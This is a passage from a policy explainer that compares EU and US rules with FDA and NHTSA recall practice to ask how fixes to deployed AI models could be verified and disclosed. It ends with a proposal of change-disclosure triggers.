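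For the medical chatbot, refusing to supply new clinics would be a withdrawal, and switching off server D would be a recall. Both definitions depend on a measure's aim, so a recall that missed the contractor's forgotten server would still count as a recall. The definition of a recall also seems to leave out copies that people run for private use, because those people aren't deployers. The 2026 amendments to the Act kept both definitions, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

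Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, providers of high-risk systems will have to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall any system they have reason to think breaks the Act's rules, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must also investigate the cause and tell the authorities what was wrong and what they did about it. Article 20 doesn't require providers to count corrected copies or customers to reply to the notice.

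Article 79 comes closer to requiring full coverage. When a national authority orders a correction, the company has to make it in all the affected systems it has supplied in the EU, but the article doesn't specify what evidence the company must produce.

Article 20 doesn't apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, it starts on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the EU postponed these duties in its 2026 amendments.

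Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 93*, it can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and Article 101 lets it fine providers that don't comply. But the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, not for the models inside them, so it is unclear what a company would have to do to recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

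The Commission could still obtain evidence of coverage in a particular case. It may hold talks with a provider before requesting a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a lab could commit to report each week what share of its copies had the fix.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's requirements. It calls for companies to report serious incidents and how they responded, but it doesn't require evidence that a correction reached every copy of a model.

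### US state laws, and federal bills that are not law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't give the state power to recall a model, and it doesn't require developers to provide evidence that a fix reached every deployed copy.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A lab that claimed to have fixed such a danger everywhere, knowing that old copies remained, could be breaking the law. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover a similar false claim to have fixed a chatbot's flattery everywhere.

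New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has similar requirements, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it doesn't require evidence of coverage either.

At the federal level, there are only proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the three main ones, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, but blocking a release does nothing about copies that are already running. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could in principle inspect a lab's inventory after a fix.

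### How the FDA checks a recall

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, medical devices and most food in the United States. After a recall, the company contacts some of its consignees (the businesses and people that received the product) to find out whether they got the notice and acted on it. The FDA calls these contacts effectiveness checks.

FindLaw's *Recall strategy*, a copy of the regulation, lists five levels. The last column of the table shows how well each level would work if 50 of 1,000 consignees had failed to act, assuming the company picks whom to contact at random and gets honest answers.

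| Level | Share of consignees contacted | Number out of 1,000 | Chance of finding at least one of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1,000 | 100% |
| B | More than 10%, decided case by case | 101 to 999 | Over 99% |
| C | 10% | 100 | Over 99% |
| D | 2% | 20 | About 65% |
| E | None | 0 | 0% |

A fixed percentage works less well for a small recall. With 100 consignees, a Level D check would contact only two, so if five had failed to act, it would have about a 10% chance of finding any of them. A lab that supplies a model to a few partner clouds should therefore contact all of them.

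The company also reports its progress, usually every two to four weeks, until the FDA ends the recall. eCFR's *Recall status reports* lists what these reports should contain, and a lab could adapt each item to a behavior fix.

| FDA status report | Possible equivalent for a behavior fix |
|---|---|
| Consignees notified, with the date and method | Partner clouds and customers that the lab told about the fix |
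| Consignees that responded, and the stock they held | Those that replied, and how many stale copies they were running |
| Consignees that didn't respond | The same |
| Products returned or corrected | Copies updated or shut down |
| Effectiveness checks and their results | Test prompts, hash comparisons or attestations, with results |
| Expected completion date | The same |

The FDA decides when a recall is over. Anthropic itself decided when its 2025 incident was over, and it closed the log a day before the fix was complete on Amazon Bedrock.

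The FDA's system has weaknesses too. According to the FDA, these regulations are general guidance for voluntary recalls, although other laws let it order recalls of certain products. A 2008 edition of its manual, *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, describes the checks as covering "all known, affected consignees", so a company could pass them with an incomplete customer list. The manual also says a company may be unable to check a recall that extends to individual consumers. The checks cover whether people acted on the notice, not whether the corrected product works.

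### How NHTSA counts repaired cars

Carmakers have to report how many recalled vehicles they have repaired to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) describes the process. The maker notifies NHTSA of the defect, writes to owners within 60 days and offers a free repair. It then reports its progress for eight quarters, followed by three annual reports. NHTSA calculates the completion rate as

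vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

The number remedied includes vehicles that turned out not to need a repair. Suppose a recall covers 100,000 cars, of which workshops have repaired or cleared 60,000 and owners have scrapped 10,000. The completion rate excludes the scrapped cars, so it is 60,000 out of 90,000, or 66.7%.

A lab could reasonably make the same deduction for copies it has shut down. If it also deducted copies it couldn't reach, it would report higher coverage without fixing any more copies. An outside check would help, because NHTSA can't verify the makers' repairs or deductions from the data it receives.

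Of the vehicles that major makers recalled between 2010 and 2022, 61% had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of reporting. The share ranged from 52% for 2015 recalls to 69% for 2022 recalls. Recalls seem to reach more vehicles when the remedy is available sooner. They reached roughly 80% when it was available within 60 days and roughly 50% when it took a year. CarPro's *Recalls hit 28 million vehicles in 2025* cites an estimate by the company Recall Masters that about 50.3% of the vehicles recalled in 2025 had been repaired by February 2026.

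NHTSA compares each recall's progress with a forecast. If a recall falls short, the agency can ask the maker to notify owners again or submit extra reports, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Persistent contact can help. In the recall of Takata air bags, which had caused 27 deaths in the United States, makers contacted owners at least monthly, offered loaner cars and mobile repairs, and eventually fixed almost 80% of the vehicles.

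Owners don't have to get a recalled car repaired, much as customers can stay on a pinned model. But US law prohibits companies from selling new cars with open safety recalls or renting them out. A similar rule for AI could stop a cloud provider from starting new copies of a version with a known dangerous fault, while giving existing customers more time to switch.

### Recalls that need only a software update

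Software updates can reach more cars because the owner doesn't need to visit a workshop. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* covers recalls that reached eight quarters of reporting in 2025, and gives their completion rates at that point. Tesla fixed its five largest recalls on the list with over-the-air software updates, and their rates were 96.5% to 99.7%. Its seven smaller recalls, most of which needed a workshop visit, had rates of 69.4% to 88.7%. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages and other circumstances differ. Three of the seven smaller recalls also covered fewer than 140 cars each.

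The 96.5% figure is for a recall of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which could drive through intersections unlawfully. The recall is a close parallel to a behavior fix for a language model because it corrected how software behaved. It covered 362,758 cars, so up to about 12,700 still lacked the correction after two years.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, doesn't have to wait for owners. It recalled its cars because they sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo states that it owns every affected vehicle and that all of them have the new software. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the recall covered 3,067 vehicles and that Waymo had repaired them all by November 17, more than three weeks before it filed the report.

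Updating every car didn't settle whether the fix worked. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. It is unclear whether the fix was inadequate or the final update hadn't yet reached those cars. The time of each incident and the software version the car was running would show which was true.

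The wording of a completion claim also matters. In June 2026 Waymo took 13 days to distribute a fix for cars that drove into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the software reached "all vehicles capable of driverless operation", which may exclude cars that weren't ready to drive without a person. In another recall, over flooded roads, all affected vehicles had an update by April 20, but NHTSA (2026) describes it as an interim measure. It restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather while Waymo developed the remedy. Similarly, a lab that adds a system prompt while it retrains a model should state which of the two fixes its coverage figure describes.

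### What carries over to AI models

A recall works best when the company has a list of buyers, units it can count and a deadline. The share of units that gets fixed then depends largely on who has to act.

| Recall | Who has to act | Reported completion | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars from major makers, 2010–2022 | The owner takes the car to a workshop | 61% by the fifth quarter | Pinned versions and isolated networks |
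| Tesla's five largest | The car downloads an update | 96.5% to 99.7% after eight quarters | Phones and laptops |
| Waymo's school-bus recall | The company updates its own fleet | 100% before it filed the report | A lab's own servers |

Hosted models can meet all three conditions. The lab or cloud provider has accounts for its customers, can count running copies, and can report within hours or days instead of every quarter. For the medical chatbot, a regulator could require a first count within 24 hours of the fix and daily counts after that.

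A lab would need to change NHTSA's counting method in one respect, by recounting the fixed servers each time instead of adding each quarter's repairs to the total, as a carmaker can. A repaired car usually stays repaired, but a rollback can undo the fix on a server, so the lab would also need to keep checking after it first reached 100%.

Models also lack an equivalent of the vehicle identification number, which is unique to each car. All copies of a model version share the same weight hash, so counting them requires giving each copy its own ID.

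Downloaded weights meet none of the three conditions, because the developer can't trace or count the copies. A deadline would have little effect when nobody can identify who must meet it. A regulator could still require the developer to publish a warning and a corrected version, and require large hosting sites to remove the faulty one. Those sites could report how many files they had removed, but nobody could calculate a completion rate without knowing the total number of copies.

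### A proposal for deciding when to disclose a change

Car and medical recalls begin with a notice, but AI companies often change a model without one. Laws that require a notice can be vague about which changes count. The AI Act, for example, defines a "substantial modification" of an AI system as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall proposed three triggers that are more specific.

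| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tool access or a similar part | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

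The proposal offers numerical thresholds only as illustrations and leaves open which behaviors should count. It predicts that companies will resist parts of it because it would raise their costs and limit their freedom to change models quietly. As precedent, it cites makers of aircraft, medicines and medical devices, which already work under formal rules for disclosing changes.

Abraham and Bucknall worry that companies would tune their models to the reference prompts while behavior changed elsewhere. They think regulators could reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by regularly replacing the prompts or giving qualified outsiders a private set. Anthropic's experiment with ethical dilemmas suggests that the concern is realistic.

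The triggers could also miss a narrow fix. Editing the medical chatbot's system prompt would set off the component trigger, but retraining the model to stop the double-dose advice might set off none of them. Such a small correction might barely change the overall scores, and the component trigger covers the parts around the model, not its weights. A regulator could close this gap by requiring disclosure of any change meant to correct a safety fault, whatever its effect on the scores.

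Disclosure would show when a change was made but not how far it had spread. For hosted models, where Abraham and Bucknall think their proposal applies most directly, regulators could add the FDA's method. They would then require regular status reports on each disclosed safety fix until they agreed that the correction was complete.
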